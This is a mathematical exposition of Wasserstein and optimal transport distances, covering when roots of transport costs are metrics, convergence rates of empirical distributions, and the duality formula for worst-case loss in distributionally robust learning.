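For distributions without finite support, Peyré uses conditional distributions instead of dividing by q_j. He draws Y from Q, then draws X and Z independently given Y, each from its conditional distribution in its own plan. If both plans send each point to a single destination, this amounts to applying one map after the other.

The conditional distributions exist on any complete separable metric space, including Euclidean space. They can fail to exist on other spaces, and *Gluing Lemmas and Skorohod Representations*, by Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, shows that gluing can then fail too. The example uses a set I of numbers between 0 and 1 such that neither I nor its complement J contains a measurable set of positive length. The space consists of separate copies of the whole interval, I and J. One coupling pairs numbers in the interval with their copies in I, and another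 pairs them with their copies in J. Both couplings have the uniform distribution on the interval as a marginal, but gluing them would require a number that belongs to both I and J, which is impossible.

The triangle inequality still holds on this space. *An elementary proof of the triangle inequality for the Wasserstein metric* (Clement and Desch, 2007) proves it for every separable metric space without needing conditional distributions in full generality. We can see why this is possible by cutting the space into countably many cells of diameter at most ε and using the finite formula to match arrivals to departures cell by cell. The second leg of a route may then start at a different point from where the first leg ended, but both points lie in the same cell, so closing the gap adds at most ε to the length of the route. Minkowski's inequality then gives the triangle inequality with an extra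 ε on the right, and ε can be as small as we like.

Another proof, by Golse (2023), in *A Duality-Based Proof of the Triangle Inequality for the Wasserstein Distances*, avoids joining plans altogether and works with dual prices. Take ρ = 2, and let the carrier move probability from P to R at prices that satisfy f(z) − g(x) ≤ d(x, z)². For any η > 0, define a price at the middle points by

h(y) = sup_z { f(z) − (1 + 1/η) d(y, z)² }

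By definition, f(z) − h(y) is at most (1 + 1/η) d(y, z)². Also, h(y) − g(x) is at most (1 + η) d(x, y)², because

d(x, z)² ≤ (d(x, y) + d(y, z))² ≤ (1 + η) d(x, y)² + (1 + 1/η) d(y, z)²

The carrier's profit thus splits at Q into two parts, and each part respects the costs of its own leg, up to a factor. Since the best profit equals the discrepancy,

OT_c(R, P) ≤ (1 + η) OT_c(Q, P) + (1 + 1/η) OT_c(R, Q)

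The right side is smallest when η is the ratio of the two square roots, and it then equals the square of their sum. In the numerical case above, the roots are 0.5 and 1.5, so η = 3 and the right side is 4 × 1/4 + 4/3 × 9/4 = 4, which is (0.5 + 1.5)². Golse uses a similar inequality for other exponents.

These alternatives add little for robust learning, because the data are nearly always in a finite set or a Euclidean space, where gluing works. Golse had in mind quantum versions of the Wasserstein distance, for which gluing can fail. Whether they satisfy the triangle inequality was an open question when Golse wrote.

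### Squared distance without the root

Let the cost be squared distance on the line, and take point masses at 0, 1/2 and 1. Moving one point mass to another moves all the probability the same distance, so the discrepancy is 1/4 between neighbouring point masses and 1 between the outer two. Since 1 > 1/4 + 1/4, the triangle inequality fails. The square roots of these discrepancies satisfy it with equality, because 1 = 1/2 + 1/2.

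Adding more intermediate steps makes the triangle inequality fail by more. Going from 0 to 1 in n equal steps gives a total discrepancy of n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so a long enough chain of intermediate distributions can bring the total as close to zero as we like.

*Some remarks about solenoids, 3* (2012) notes that when a power above 1 of a metric breaks the triangle inequality, it still satisfies a weaker version with an extra constant factor on the right. For squared distance the factor is 2, and setting η = 1 in Golse's inequality shows that the same factor works for distributions: OT_c(R, P) ≤ 2 (OT_c(Q, P) + OT_c(R, Q)).

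### Costs that depend on direction

The discrepancy isn't symmetric if upward moves on the line cost twice as much as downward ones, because turning the point mass at 0 into the point mass at 1 then costs twice as much as turning it back.

Without symmetry, the other properties of a metric still hold. The proof of the triangle inequality uses gluing and Minkowski's inequality, neither of which reverses a plan, so it still works as long as we keep the order of the arguments. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an asymmetric discrepancy for agents that learn to reach goals, where getting from one state to another can be harder than getting back. It proves that if the cost between states has every property of a metric except symmetry, so does the discrepancy between distributions of states.

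### Moves that cost nothing

A popular way to weight the features of a data point is the Mahalanobis distance,

d_Λ(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ Λ (x − x′))

where Λ is a symmetric matrix that is positive semidefinite, meaning that the expression under the root is never negative. If it is zero for some x ≠ x′, moves in that direction are free. For example, let Λ be the 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0. The distance then ignores the vertical coordinate, so the point masses at (0, 0) and (0, 1,000) have a discrepancy of zero. The same goes for any two distributions whose horizontal coordinates have the same distribution. A plan can match the horizontal coordinates exactly and rearrange the vertical ones without charge.

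Symmetry and the triangle inequality still hold, so the root of the discrepancy is a pseudometric. It becomes a metric if we drop the ignored coordinates from the data, or add a small positive number to every diagonal entry of Λ, which gives every move a positive cost.

This case can easily arise by accident. Blanchet and colleagues state the theorem under the assumption that the transport cost is zero only when a point doesn't move, but a few paragraphs later they allow any positive semidefinite Λ. Their stated problem for fitting Λ is to minimise the total squared distance between pairs of examples that should be close, while keeping the total squared distance between pairs that should be far apart above a constant. Both totals are linear in Λ, so the solution puts all the weight on the single direction with the smallest ratio of the first total to the second. With two or more features,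 the transport cost under the fitted matrix is then zero in some directions, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Several pseudometrics can combine into a metric. *Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow* (2026) uses each matrix in a family of positive semidefinite matrices to define a distance between two distributions, then takes the largest of these distances. The maximum satisfies the triangle inequality because each of these distances does. Under the paper's conditions, the maximum is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

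### Forbidden moves

The earlier cost function is infinite between examples with different labels and otherwise equals the squared distance between their features. The discrepancy is therefore infinite whenever two distributions have different label proportions, even if one is 30% spam and the other 31%. A metric must be finite, so the square root of this discrepancy is only an extended metric.

The triangle inequality holds here with infinite values allowed. If x and z have different labels, then any third point y has a different label from at least one of them, so the total distance from x to z through y is also infinite. Distributions with finite discrepancies between them have the same label proportions, and on each class of such distributions the root of the discrepancy is an ordinary metric.

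Other bans break the triangle inequality. Suppose an adversary may change the brightness of an image by at most 8 grey levels, at a cost equal to the change, and any larger change has infinite cost. Going from 0 to 8 and then from 8 to 16 costs 16, but going directly from 0 to 16 has infinite cost. No choice of ρ helps, since every root of infinity is infinite. A ban preserves the triangle inequality only if no series of permitted changes adds up to a forbidden one.

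### Exponents below 1

The proof used ρ ≥ 1 only to make t^ρ convex, but the theorem is false without this condition. Take c(x, y) = |x − y|^(1/2) and ρ = 1/2. Then c^(1/ρ) = c² = |x − y|, which is a metric on the line, so every other condition holds. The theorem would then imply that the squared discrepancy OT_c² is a metric, but it is not.

The discrepancy between the point masses at 0 and 1 is 1. The discrepancy between either point mass and the even mixture of the two is 1/2, because half of the probability has to move a distance of 1. The squared discrepancy violates the triangle inequality here, because it is 1 between the point masses, while the squared discrepancies from each point mass to the mixture add up to only 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

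However, OT_c itself is a metric, because the square root of distance obeys the triangle inequality and the theorem therefore applies with ρ = 1. Peyré and Cuturi state more generally that when the cost is distance raised to any power between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is a metric without taking a root.

The example works for any two points x and y with a positive, finite and symmetric cost. The equal mixture of the two point masses is at a discrepancy of c(x, y)/2 from each of them. For s > 1, the s-th powers of these two discrepancies add up to 2 (c(x, y)/2)^s, which is less than c(x, y)^s, the s-th power of the discrepancy between the point masses. This violates the triangle inequality, so no power above 1 of a discrepancy is a metric if the distributions include such mixtures.

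### The conditions are necessary

For two point masses there is only one plan, which moves everything from one point to the other. The discrepancy between them is therefore the cost itself:

OT_c(δ_x, δ_y) = c(x, y)

where δ_x is the point mass at x. Among point masses, OT_c^(1/ρ) is simply c^(1/ρ). If OT_c^(1/ρ) is a metric on a set of distributions that includes all point masses, then c must be symmetric and zero only between identical points, and c^(1/ρ) must obey the triangle inequality. The mixtures above show that ρ must be at least 1. So when there are at least two data points and all costs are finite, the conditions on c and ρ are not just sufficient but exact.

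This makes the metric property easy to check, because we only have to examine single data points, pairs and triples, not distributions. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) remarks that none of the cost functions it uses is a metric on the data. By the point-mass argument, none of its discrepancies can be a metric before taking a root either.

### Which values of ρ work

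If c^(1/ρ) is a metric for one value of ρ, it is also a metric for every larger value. Suppose d = c^(1/ρ) is a metric and ρ′ > ρ. Then c^(1/ρ′) = d^s, where s = ρ/ρ′ lies between 0 and 1. The triangle inequality for d^s follows from the one for d if (a + b)^s ≤ a^s + b^s for all non-negative a and b. Dividing both sides by (a + b)^s reduces this to the case a + b = 1. Then a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a ≤ a^s and b ≤ b^s, which gives a^s + b^s ≥ a + b = 1.

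*Notes on metrics, measures, and dimensions* calls d^s the snowflake transform of d, a name that comes from the Koch snowflake, an infinitely crinkled curve. Under the square root of distance, a trip from 0 to 1 in n equal steps has total length n × √(1/n) = √n, so adding steps makes the trip longer, whereas under squared distance it made the trip shorter.

Therefore, if any value works, there is a smallest one that does, and every larger value works too. In the following table, t is the distance between two points on the real line.

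| Cost of a move of length t > 0 | Smallest ρ that works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| √t | 1 |
| t | 1 |
| t² | 2 |
| t + t² | 2 |
| t³ | 3 |
| exp(t) − 1 | none |

In the first row, the optimal plan moves as little probability as possible, and the discrepancy is the total variation distance, as the lecture notes *OT Lecture 1* point out. The cost t + t² is not a power of ordinary distance, but its square root is a concave function of t that starts at zero. Such functions always satisfy the triangle inequality on the line. No root of order below 2 works for this cost, because t² dominates over long distances.

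Choosing a larger ρ than necessary doesn't change the ambiguity sets, because OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ r is equivalent to OT_c(P, P̂)^(1/ρ) ≤ r^(1/ρ). Only the numerical value of the radius changes. However, a larger ρ makes the metric less informative. With ρ = 100, discrepancies of 1 and 1,000 become distances of 1 and about 1.07.

On a finite set of points, if the cost is finite, symmetric and positive between different points, there is always a ρ for which the cost raised to the power 1/ρ satisfies the triangle inequality. Let m and M be the smallest and largest costs between different points. A detour through a third point has two legs that each cost at least m, so the triangle inequality holds whenever M^(1/ρ) ≤ 2 m^(1/ρ), which means ρ ≥ log₂(M/m). For example, if moving from A to B and from B to C costs 1 each, and moving from A to C costs 100, the smallest ρ that works is log₂ 100, or about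 6.64.

That bound can be far too cautious for other costs. *Modulus metrics on networks* (2018) studies how far we can raise the power of a metric on a finite set before the triangle inequality fails. Some power above 1 works if the set has no "flat" triangles, where the detour is exactly as long as the direct route. Three points on a line form a flat triangle, so no power above 1 works for them. At the corners of a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the squared distances are 9, 16 and 25. Since 9 + 16 = 25, squared distance is a metric on these three points without taking a root. The same is true of any finite set in Euclidean space unless three of its points form an angle of more than 90 degrees. A training sample could meet this condition, but that would not help if the adversary can also move probability to points outside the sample.

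### A cost for which no root works

With infinitely many points, a suitable ρ may not exist. Any workable ρ puts a limit on how fast costs can grow. Since c(x, z)^(1/ρ) can't exceed the sum of two terms, it is at most twice the larger one, so c(x, z) is at most 2^ρ times the larger of c(x, y) and c(y, z). For the cost exp(|x − y|) − 1, take the points 0, t and 2t. The ratio of the direct cost to the cost of one leg is

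(e^(2t) − 1)/(e^t − 1) = e^t + 1

For every ρ, this ratio exceeds 2^ρ once t is large enough, so the triangle inequality fails for sufficiently distant points. With ρ = 10, for example, it has failed by t = 7, where the ratio is about 1,098 and the limit is 1,024.

This problem does not arise if the data lie in an interval of length L, because any ρ of at least e^L makes c^(1/ρ) a concave function of distance. But restricting the data to an interval does not work for every cost. For the cost exp(−1/|x − y|), set to zero when x = y, the ratio for the same three points is e^(1/(2t)), which grows without limit as t shrinks to zero.

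There is still a way to get a metric from the exponential cost, by rescaling distances inside the cost function instead of taking a root afterwards. Let Φ(t) = e^t − 1, and define the distance between P and Q as the smallest k > 0 for which some coupling has

E[Φ(|X − Y|/k)] ≤ 1

with distance zero if P = Q. This is an Orlicz-Wasserstein distance. *On Excess Mass Behavior in Gaussian Mixture Models with Orlicz-Wasserstein Distances* (2023) proves the triangle inequality for convex Φ by the argument that gave Minkowski's inequality above. If two plans achieve k₁ and k₂, glue them. On every route, the total length divided by k₁ + k₂ is a weighted average of the two scaled legs, so by convexity the glued plan achieves k₁ + k₂. With Φ(t) = t^ρ, the same definition gives back the Wasserstein distance of order ρ. The construction extends to any increasing function that applies a convex function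 to a concave one, including all twice continuously differentiable ones, as shown by Sturm (2011), in *Generalized Orlicz Spaces and Wasserstein Distances for Convex-Concave Scale Functions*.

Under this distance, point masses at x and y are |x − y|/log 2 apart, about 1.44 times the ordinary distance between x and y. The ball of radius 1 around P̂ contains exactly the distributions P with OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ 1. At any other radius r, the ball generally differs from the set where OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ r, because k rescales each move before the exponential is applied, while r limits the average cost afterwards.

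## The Wasserstein distance of order rho

When the cost of a move is a power of a metric d on data points, so that c = d^ρ with ρ ≥ 1, the ρ-th root of the optimal transport discrepancy is the Wasserstein distance of order ρ:

W_ρ(P, P̂) = OT_c(P, P̂)^(1/ρ) = inf_{γ ∈ Γ(P, P̂)} (E_γ[d(Z, Ẑ)^ρ])^(1/ρ)

W_ρ satisfies the triangle inequality, by gluing and Minkowski's inequality. Taking the ρ-th root also restores the units. If d is in metres, then OT_c is in metres to the power ρ, but W_ρ is in metres. The W_ρ distance between the point masses at x and y is d(x, y) for every order ρ.

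Roland Dobrushin named the distance after Leonid Vaserstein in 1970, having found it in Vaserstein's work on Markov processes. Kantorovich had defined it about thirty years earlier, so some authors prefer "Kantorovich distance". Computer scientists often call W_1 the earth mover's distance.

### Radius conventions

Some papers, such as Blanchet and colleagues' paper on learning the cost from data, use the name "Wasserstein distance" for the discrepancy before taking the root. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, define the distance with the root, but their radius bounds the discrepancy, so the square root of the radius appears in their formula for the worst-case return of a portfolio under a squared cost. Kuhn and colleagues use both kinds of ball and write r for the radius of each.

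Converting between the two is easy:

- OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ r is the same condition as W_ρ(P, P̂) ≤ r^(1/ρ).
- W_ρ(P, P̂) ≤ r is the same condition as OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ r^ρ.

The discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance are equal at order 1, but at other orders confusing them changes the ambiguity set. In the three-point example, the discrepancy under squared distance is 2.5. A ball of radius 2 contains P if the radius bounds W_2, because 2.5 is less than 2² = 4, but not if it bounds the discrepancy. For radii below 1, bounding the discrepancy gives the larger ball. A radius of 0.01 on the discrepancy allows W_2 to reach 0.1, ten times the limit if the same radius were applied to W_2.

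### Why moments must be finite

The moment of order ρ of a distribution P is E_P[d(Z, z₀)^ρ], where z₀ is a fixed point. Only one transport plan turns the point mass at z₀ into P, and its transport cost is this moment. If the moment is infinite, so is the distance from P to the point mass. If P and P̂ both have finite moments of order ρ, then W_ρ(P, P̂) is finite by the triangle inequality, using the point mass as the intermediate distribution. Whether the moment is finite doesn't depend on z₀, because switching to another point changes each distance d(Z, z₀) by at most a constant.

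An empirical distribution has finite moments of every order, so a W_ρ ball around it contains only distributions with a finite moment of order ρ. This can exclude the true distribution. For example, suppose the data have density 2/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 2 but an infinite second moment. The W_1 distance between this distribution and any sample is finite, but the W_2 distance is infinite, so no W_2 ball around the sample contains the true distribution, however large the radius or the sample.

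Finite moments guarantee a finite distance between two distributions, but they aren't necessary for one. If we shift a distribution with infinite moments to the right by 1, the shifted copy is at a W_2 distance of 1 from the original.

### What the order changes

Higher orders give more weight to long moves. In the three-point example, W_1 is 1.5 and W_2 is about 1.58. The difference is small because the moves have similar lengths.

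Suppose a distribution has all its probability at 0. One adversary moves 1% of it to 100, and another moves all of it to 1. W_1 is 1 in both cases, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, but W_2 is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10 for the first adversary and 1 for the second. In general, moving a share ε of a point mass a distance t gives W_ρ = ε^(1/ρ) t.

| Order | W_ρ if 1% moves 100 | W_ρ if everything moves 1 | Farthest that 1% can move if W_ρ ≤ 1 |
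|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| infinity | 100 | 1 | 1 |

At order 1, the adversary can use its whole budget to create a few extreme outliers. At high orders, it gains little by concentrating on a few points, and the ball comes to resemble a set of small perturbations of the whole sample. Which order a learner can use depends on how fast the loss grows.

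W_ρ never falls as the order rises. To prove this, take σ > ρ ≥ 1 and any coupling. The function t^(σ/ρ) is convex, so Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, gives

(E[d(Z, Ẑ)^ρ])^(σ/ρ) ≤ E[d(Z, Ẑ)^σ]

Taking the σ-th root gives (E[d^ρ])^(1/ρ) ≤ (E[d^σ])^(1/σ). The left side is at least W_ρ for every coupling, so the infimum of the right side over couplings, W_σ, is also at least W_ρ. The ball for the higher order therefore lies inside the ball of the same radius for the lower order.

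This nesting can fail when the radius bounds the discrepancy instead. If all the mass moves a distance of 0.1, the discrepancy is 0.1 at order 1 and 0.01 at order 2. A radius of 0.05 therefore excludes this shift at order 1 but allows it at order 2.

If no two data points are more than L apart, there is also a bound in the other direction. In that case d^σ ≤ L^(σ−ρ) d^ρ, so W_σ ≤ L^(1−ρ/σ) W_ρ^(ρ/σ). With L = 100 and W_1 = 1, this gives W_2 ≤ √100 = 10, and the adversary who moves 1% of the mass to 100 reaches this bound.

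### A single price list at order 1

In the general dual, a carrier buys probability at prices g and sells it at prices f. At order 1 the carrier needs only one list. Given g, the best selling prices are

f(z) = inf_ẑ { g(ẑ) + d(z, ẑ) }

For any other point z′, the triangle inequality gives d(z, ẑ) ≤ d(z, z′) + d(z′, ẑ), and hence f(z) ≤ d(z, z′) + f(z′). The values of f at two points therefore never differ by more than the distance between the points, so f is 1-Lipschitz.

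The carrier can now lower the buying prices as far as the constraints allow, to g(ẑ) = sup_z { f(z) − d(z, ẑ) }. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, nothing inside the supremum exceeds f(ẑ), and the choice z = ẑ attains it. So g = f, and the dual becomes

W_1(P, P̂) = sup { E_P[f(Z)] − E_P̂[f(Z)] : f is 1-Lipschitz }

This is Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, and Kuhn and colleagues derive it the same way. In the three-point example, the prices that matched each point's position are such a list.

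If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its expectations under P and P̂ therefore differ by at most L × W_1(P, P̂). In particular, W_1 on the line is at least the difference between the means.

A single price list doesn't work when the cost is squared distance on the line. Going from 0 to 1 in n equal steps costs 1/n in total, so the prices at 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1/n for every n, and must be equal. The same argument applies to any two points, so the list is constant and the carrier makes no profit.

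### Total variation as a transport cost

The 0-1 metric sets d(z, ẑ) = 1 whenever z and ẑ differ. The cost of a plan is then the share of the probability that moves at all. If a point has probability p_i under P and p̂_i under P̂, a plan can leave at most min(p_i, p̂_i) there. Some plan achieves this at every point at once, because the probability left over at the origins equals the amount that the destinations still need. Therefore

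W_1(P, P̂) = 1 − Σ_i min(p_i, p̂_i)

The right side is also the sum of p_i − p̂_i over the points where P has more probability than P̂. No event has a larger difference in probability than this set of points, so the sum is the total variation distance. In the three-point example it is 1/2, since half of the probability has to move. Raising 0 or 1 to the power ρ doesn't change it, so the discrepancy is the same at every order, and W_ρ is the ρ-th root of the total variation distance.

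Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality gives the same result. Under the 0-1 metric, the 1-Lipschitz functions are those whose values differ by at most 1. The function that maximizes the dual objective is 1 on the points where P has more probability than the other distribution and 0 elsewhere.

Some authors define total variation as Σ_i |p_i − p̂_i|, which is twice as large. *OT Lecture 1* follows this convention, so its formula for the transport cost has a factor of 1/2. A total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 5% of the data under this convention and 10% under the other.

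### Order infinity

W_∞ measures only the longest move. It is the smallest distance r for which some plan moves zero total probability farther than r.

W_∞ is also the limit of W_ρ as ρ grows. For any plan, (E[d^ρ])^(1/ρ) is at most the longest move. If a share ε > 0 of the probability moves at least t, it is also at least ε^(1/ρ) t, which approaches t as ρ grows, however small ε is. This argument covers a fixed plan. To finish the proof, Kuhn and colleagues apply the same idea to a limit of the optimal plans for increasing orders.

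A W_∞ ball of radius r around a sample lets the adversary spread the probability of each training example only within distance r of it. This is close to the usual model of adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters each input slightly to mislead a classifier. The ball excludes reweighting between groups that are far apart. For example, changing a 50/50 split between the points 0 and 50 to 60/40 gives W_1 = 5, W_2 ≈ 15.8 and W_∞ = 50. W_∞ would still be 50 if only a millionth of the probability changed groups.

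The linear program doesn't apply directly to W_∞ because the longest move isn't a linear or even convex function of the plan. Kuhn and colleagues instead use the cost function c_r, which is 0 for moves of length at most r and 1 for longer moves. W_∞ is at most r exactly when the discrepancy with cost c_r is zero. The W_∞ ball of radius r is therefore an ordinary transport ball of radius zero with cost c_r, and so is convex.

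Allowing the discrepancy with cost c_r to be as large as r, instead of requiring it to be zero, gives the Lévy-Prokhorov ball. The adversary may move up to a share r of the probability any distance, but must move the rest by at most r. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance between two distributions is the smallest r for which a transport plan between them meets these limits.

On the real line, no root of c_r is a metric when r is positive, because short moves have zero cost. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance is still a metric, as is W_∞ wherever it is finite. Their triangle inequalities follow from gluing transport plans. If one plan has a cap of r₁ and the next has a cap of r₂, the glued plan has a cap of r₁ + r₂, and the share of probability that exceeds this cap is at most the sum of the shares that exceed the original caps. The theorem on powers of the discrepancy doesn't cover these distances, because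 r changes both the cost function and the bound.

### The quantile formula

On the line, the left-to-right plan is optimal for every finite ρ ≥ 1. It sends each quantile of P̂ to the same quantile of P, so

W_ρ(P, P̂)^ρ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − F̂⁻¹(u)|^ρ du

where F⁻¹(u) and F̂⁻¹(u) are the u-quantiles of P and P̂. In the three-point example this plan is the chain, whose longest move gives W_∞ = 2.

The formula is older than the name of the distance. According to *Wasserstein metric* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Corrado Gini gave the formula for samples and orders 1 and 2 in 1914, and Salvemini and Dall'Aglio later proved it more generally. Mallows introduced the distance of order 2 to statistics and used it to prove a central limit theorem.

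The formula gives a simple answer for two normal distributions. The u-quantile of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s is m + s q(u), where q(u) is the standard normal quantile. Since q has mean 0 and mean square 1 over u between 0 and 1,

W_2² = (m − m̂)² + (s − ŝ)²

For example, if one distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 3 and standard deviation 5, they are √(9 + 16) = 5 apart. In higher dimensions, a similar formula uses the mean vectors and covariance matrices. Kuhn and colleagues note that this formula is exact for normal distributions and gives a lower bound on W_2 for all others with finite second moments. The bound is useful when the exact distance is too hard to compute.

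### What convergence means

A sequence of distributions P_n converges weakly to P if the expectation of every bounded continuous function under P_n converges to its expectation under P. W_ρ(P_n, P) tends to zero exactly when P_n converges weakly to P and its moments of order ρ converge to those of P.

The moment condition prevents a vanishing share of the probability from moving too far away. Let P_n put probability 1/n on a distant point and the rest on 0. In every case below, P_n converges weakly to the point mass at 0.

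| Distant point | W_1 | W_2 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | √n |
| √n | 1/√n | 1 |
| 1 | 1/n | 1/√n |

In the second row, P_n converges at order 1 but not at order 2. On a bounded set, the moments converge automatically, so the same sequences converge at every finite order.

Order infinity is stricter than the finite orders. In the last row, W_∞ is always 1 because some probability still moves a distance of 1. Total variation is strict in a different way, because it ignores how close points are. The point mass at 1/n converges to the point mass at 0 in W_ρ at every order, including infinity, but not in total variation.

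### How fast a sample approaches its source

A robust learning method may require the ball around the empirical distribution to contain the distribution that produced the data. The radius must then be at least the distance between the two distributions, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the expected discrepancy for independent samples of n points in k dimensions, with Euclidean distance. If the source has enough finite moments, the bounds are as follows, up to constants:

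| Dimension | Discrepancy, W_ρ^ρ | Distance, W_ρ |
|---|---|---|
| k < 2ρ | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/(2ρ)) |
| k = 2ρ | n^(−1/2) log(1 + n) | the ρ-th root of this |
| k > 2ρ | n^(−ρ/k) | n^(−1/k) |

Their theorem covers the middle column, and the last column follows from Jensen's inequality. Recent work such as *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) still uses the theorem. The original theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but Fournier (2022) gives explicit bounds in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*.

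Heavy tails slow convergence further. If the source has a finite moment of order q > ρ, the bound on the discrepancy has an extra term of order n^(−(q−ρ)/q). In one dimension, with ρ = 1 and q = 1.5, this term is of order n^(−1/3), which shrinks more slowly than the n^(−1/2) in the table.

Fournier and Guillin use simple examples to show that the rates are essentially the best possible for distributions in general. If the source puts half its probability on each of two points 1 apart, the transport plan only has to correct the sample's proportions. With 10,000 draws, these are typically off by about 0.005, so W_1 is about 0.005 and W_2 is about √0.005 ≈ 0.07. W_∞ is 1 unless the sample splits exactly in half. The same problem arises whenever the source has two separated parts, however smooth each part is.

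In high dimensions, W_ρ shrinks slowly as the sample grows because the sample points leave much of the space empty. If n points are drawn uniformly from the k-dimensional unit cube, and the cube is divided into about n cells with sides of length n^(−1/k), about 37% of the cells will contain no sample point. A fixed share of the probability in each empty cell has to move a distance proportional to the side of the cell, so W_ρ can't shrink faster than n^(−1/k). At this rate, halving the distance takes 2^k times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions.

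Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that the dimension in this rate is that of the distribution, which can be much lower than the number of coordinates. They count the balls of diameter ε needed to cover all but a small share of the probability. If this number grows like ε^(−s), with s > 2ρ, the distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/s). For example, images with a million pixels that vary in only five independent ways would typically give s = 5. The result assumes the data lie in a compact space, which excludes unbounded data.

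Their lower bound applies to every distribution on at most n points, even if the points are chosen optimally. But it describes large n, and convergence can be much faster at first. Suppose the data form two clusters in 100 dimensions, each 0.001 wide, separated by a distance of 1. Until W_1 is close to 0.001, most of the error comes from estimating the proportion of the data in each cluster, so W_1 falls at a rate of about n^(−1/2).

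The learner also needs a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. For k > 2ρ and sources with light enough tails, Fournier and Guillin show that the discrepancy exceeds a small number x with probability at most C exp(−c n x^(k/ρ)), where C and c are constants. Setting this probability to η and solving for x gives a radius for W_ρ of

(log(C/η) / (c n))^(1/k)

A W_ρ ball with this radius contains the source with probability at least 1 − η. In high dimensions, raising the confidence level increases the radius only a little, and collecting more data reduces it only a little.

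A learner can often use a much smaller ball. Blanchet and colleagues require only that, with the chosen probability, the ball contains some distribution, not necessarily the source, for which the true parameter is the best fit. For linear regression with a squared transport cost, they give a radius of order 1/n on the discrepancy when the linear model is correct and the data have finite variance. The corresponding radius for W_2 is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions and constants ignored, the W_2 radius is 0.01, compared with about 0.4 for a ball that must contain the source.

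## The worst case over a transport ball, and which results need a metric

Training against a transport ball requires finding the largest expected loss over the distributions in it. There are infinitely many of these, but duality reduces the problem to choosing a single number λ and solving a separate maximisation at each training point. Below, r bounds the discrepancy itself unless stated otherwise, and ℓ(z) is the loss at a fixed θ.

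### The dual of the worst-case loss

For any r > 0,

sup_{P : OT_c(P, P̂) ≤ r} E_P[ℓ(Z)] = min_{λ ≥ 0} { λr + (1/n) Σ_i sup_z [ℓ(z) − λc(z, ẑ_i)] }

where the inner supremum covers the points z that ẑ_i can reach at finite cost. The number λ is a price per unit of transport cost. At each training point, the adversary picks the destination with the highest loss after paying for the move. Staying put is free, so the right side is never below the average training loss.

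It is easy to see that the right side is an upper bound. Take any P in the ball and an optimal coupling γ of P and P̂. For every λ,

E_P[ℓ(Z)] = E_γ[ℓ(Z) − λc(Z, Ẑ)] + λE_γ[c(Z, Ẑ)]

The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λr, so even a badly chosen λ gives a valid upper bound on the worst case.

To show that the best λ gives equality, let v(s) be the largest expected loss that the adversary can reach with plans of total cost at most s. Mixing two plans mixes their costs and their expected losses in the same proportions, so v is concave. If v(r) is finite, some straight line with slope λ ≥ 0 touches v at r and lies on or above it everywhere else:

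v(s) ≤ v(r) + λ(s − r) for all s ≥ 0

Any plan with total cost s and expected loss E therefore satisfies E − λs ≤ v(r) − λr. We can choose a plan that sends each training point to a destination where the loss minus λ times the transport cost reaches its supremum, or comes as close as we like. Then E − λs equals the average of these suprema, or is as close to it as we like, so λr plus that average is at most v(r). Together with the upper bound, this proves the formula.

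This argument uses a non-negative cost that is zero when a point does not move, and it uses the cost's lower semicontinuity to guarantee that an optimal coupling exists. It never reverses a plan or joins two plans, so it needs neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality.

The published theorems extend the result to nominal distributions with infinitely many points. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) assumes that the cost is non-negative, lower semicontinuous and zero exactly when a point doesn't move. The loss must be upper semicontinuous, with a finite expectation under the nominal distribution. The theorem is set on a complete separable metric space, but the metric only determines which functions are continuous, and the cost need not be related to it. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt released a very similar theorem for costs of the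 form d^ρ, where d is a metric. Blanchet and Murthy's more general theorem shows that duality doesn't require the cost to have this form.

Later versions rest on even weaker assumptions. Blanchet and colleagues allow the transport cost to be zero between different points. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) uses a version that also allows infinite costs and any measurable loss bounded below.

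### A linear loss on the line

Let ℓ(z) = βz on the real line. If a training point moves by Δ, its loss changes by βΔ.

When the cost is the distance |Δ|, the adversary maximises βΔ − λ|Δ|. If λ is below |β|, this grows without limit. Otherwise the best choice is Δ = 0. The smallest λ that keeps the maximum finite is therefore |β|, so the worst case exceeds the average training loss by r|β|.

When the cost is Δ², the adversary maximises βΔ − λΔ² by choosing Δ = β/(2λ), which gains β²/(4λ). The learner's bound, λr + β²/(4λ), is smallest at λ = |β|/(2√r), where it equals √r|β|. In the worst case, every training point moves by √r in the direction that raises the loss.

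Both added terms equal |β| times the radius measured as a Wasserstein distance, which is r at order 1 and √r at order 2.

The calculation is no harder for costs that are far from a metric. In the following table, β is positive.

| Cost of a move | Gain per training point at price λ | Added to the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 if λ ≥ β, otherwise infinite | rβ |
| Squared distance | β²/(4λ) | √r β |
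| Distance, doubled for upward moves | 0 if λ ≥ β/2, otherwise infinite | rβ/2 |
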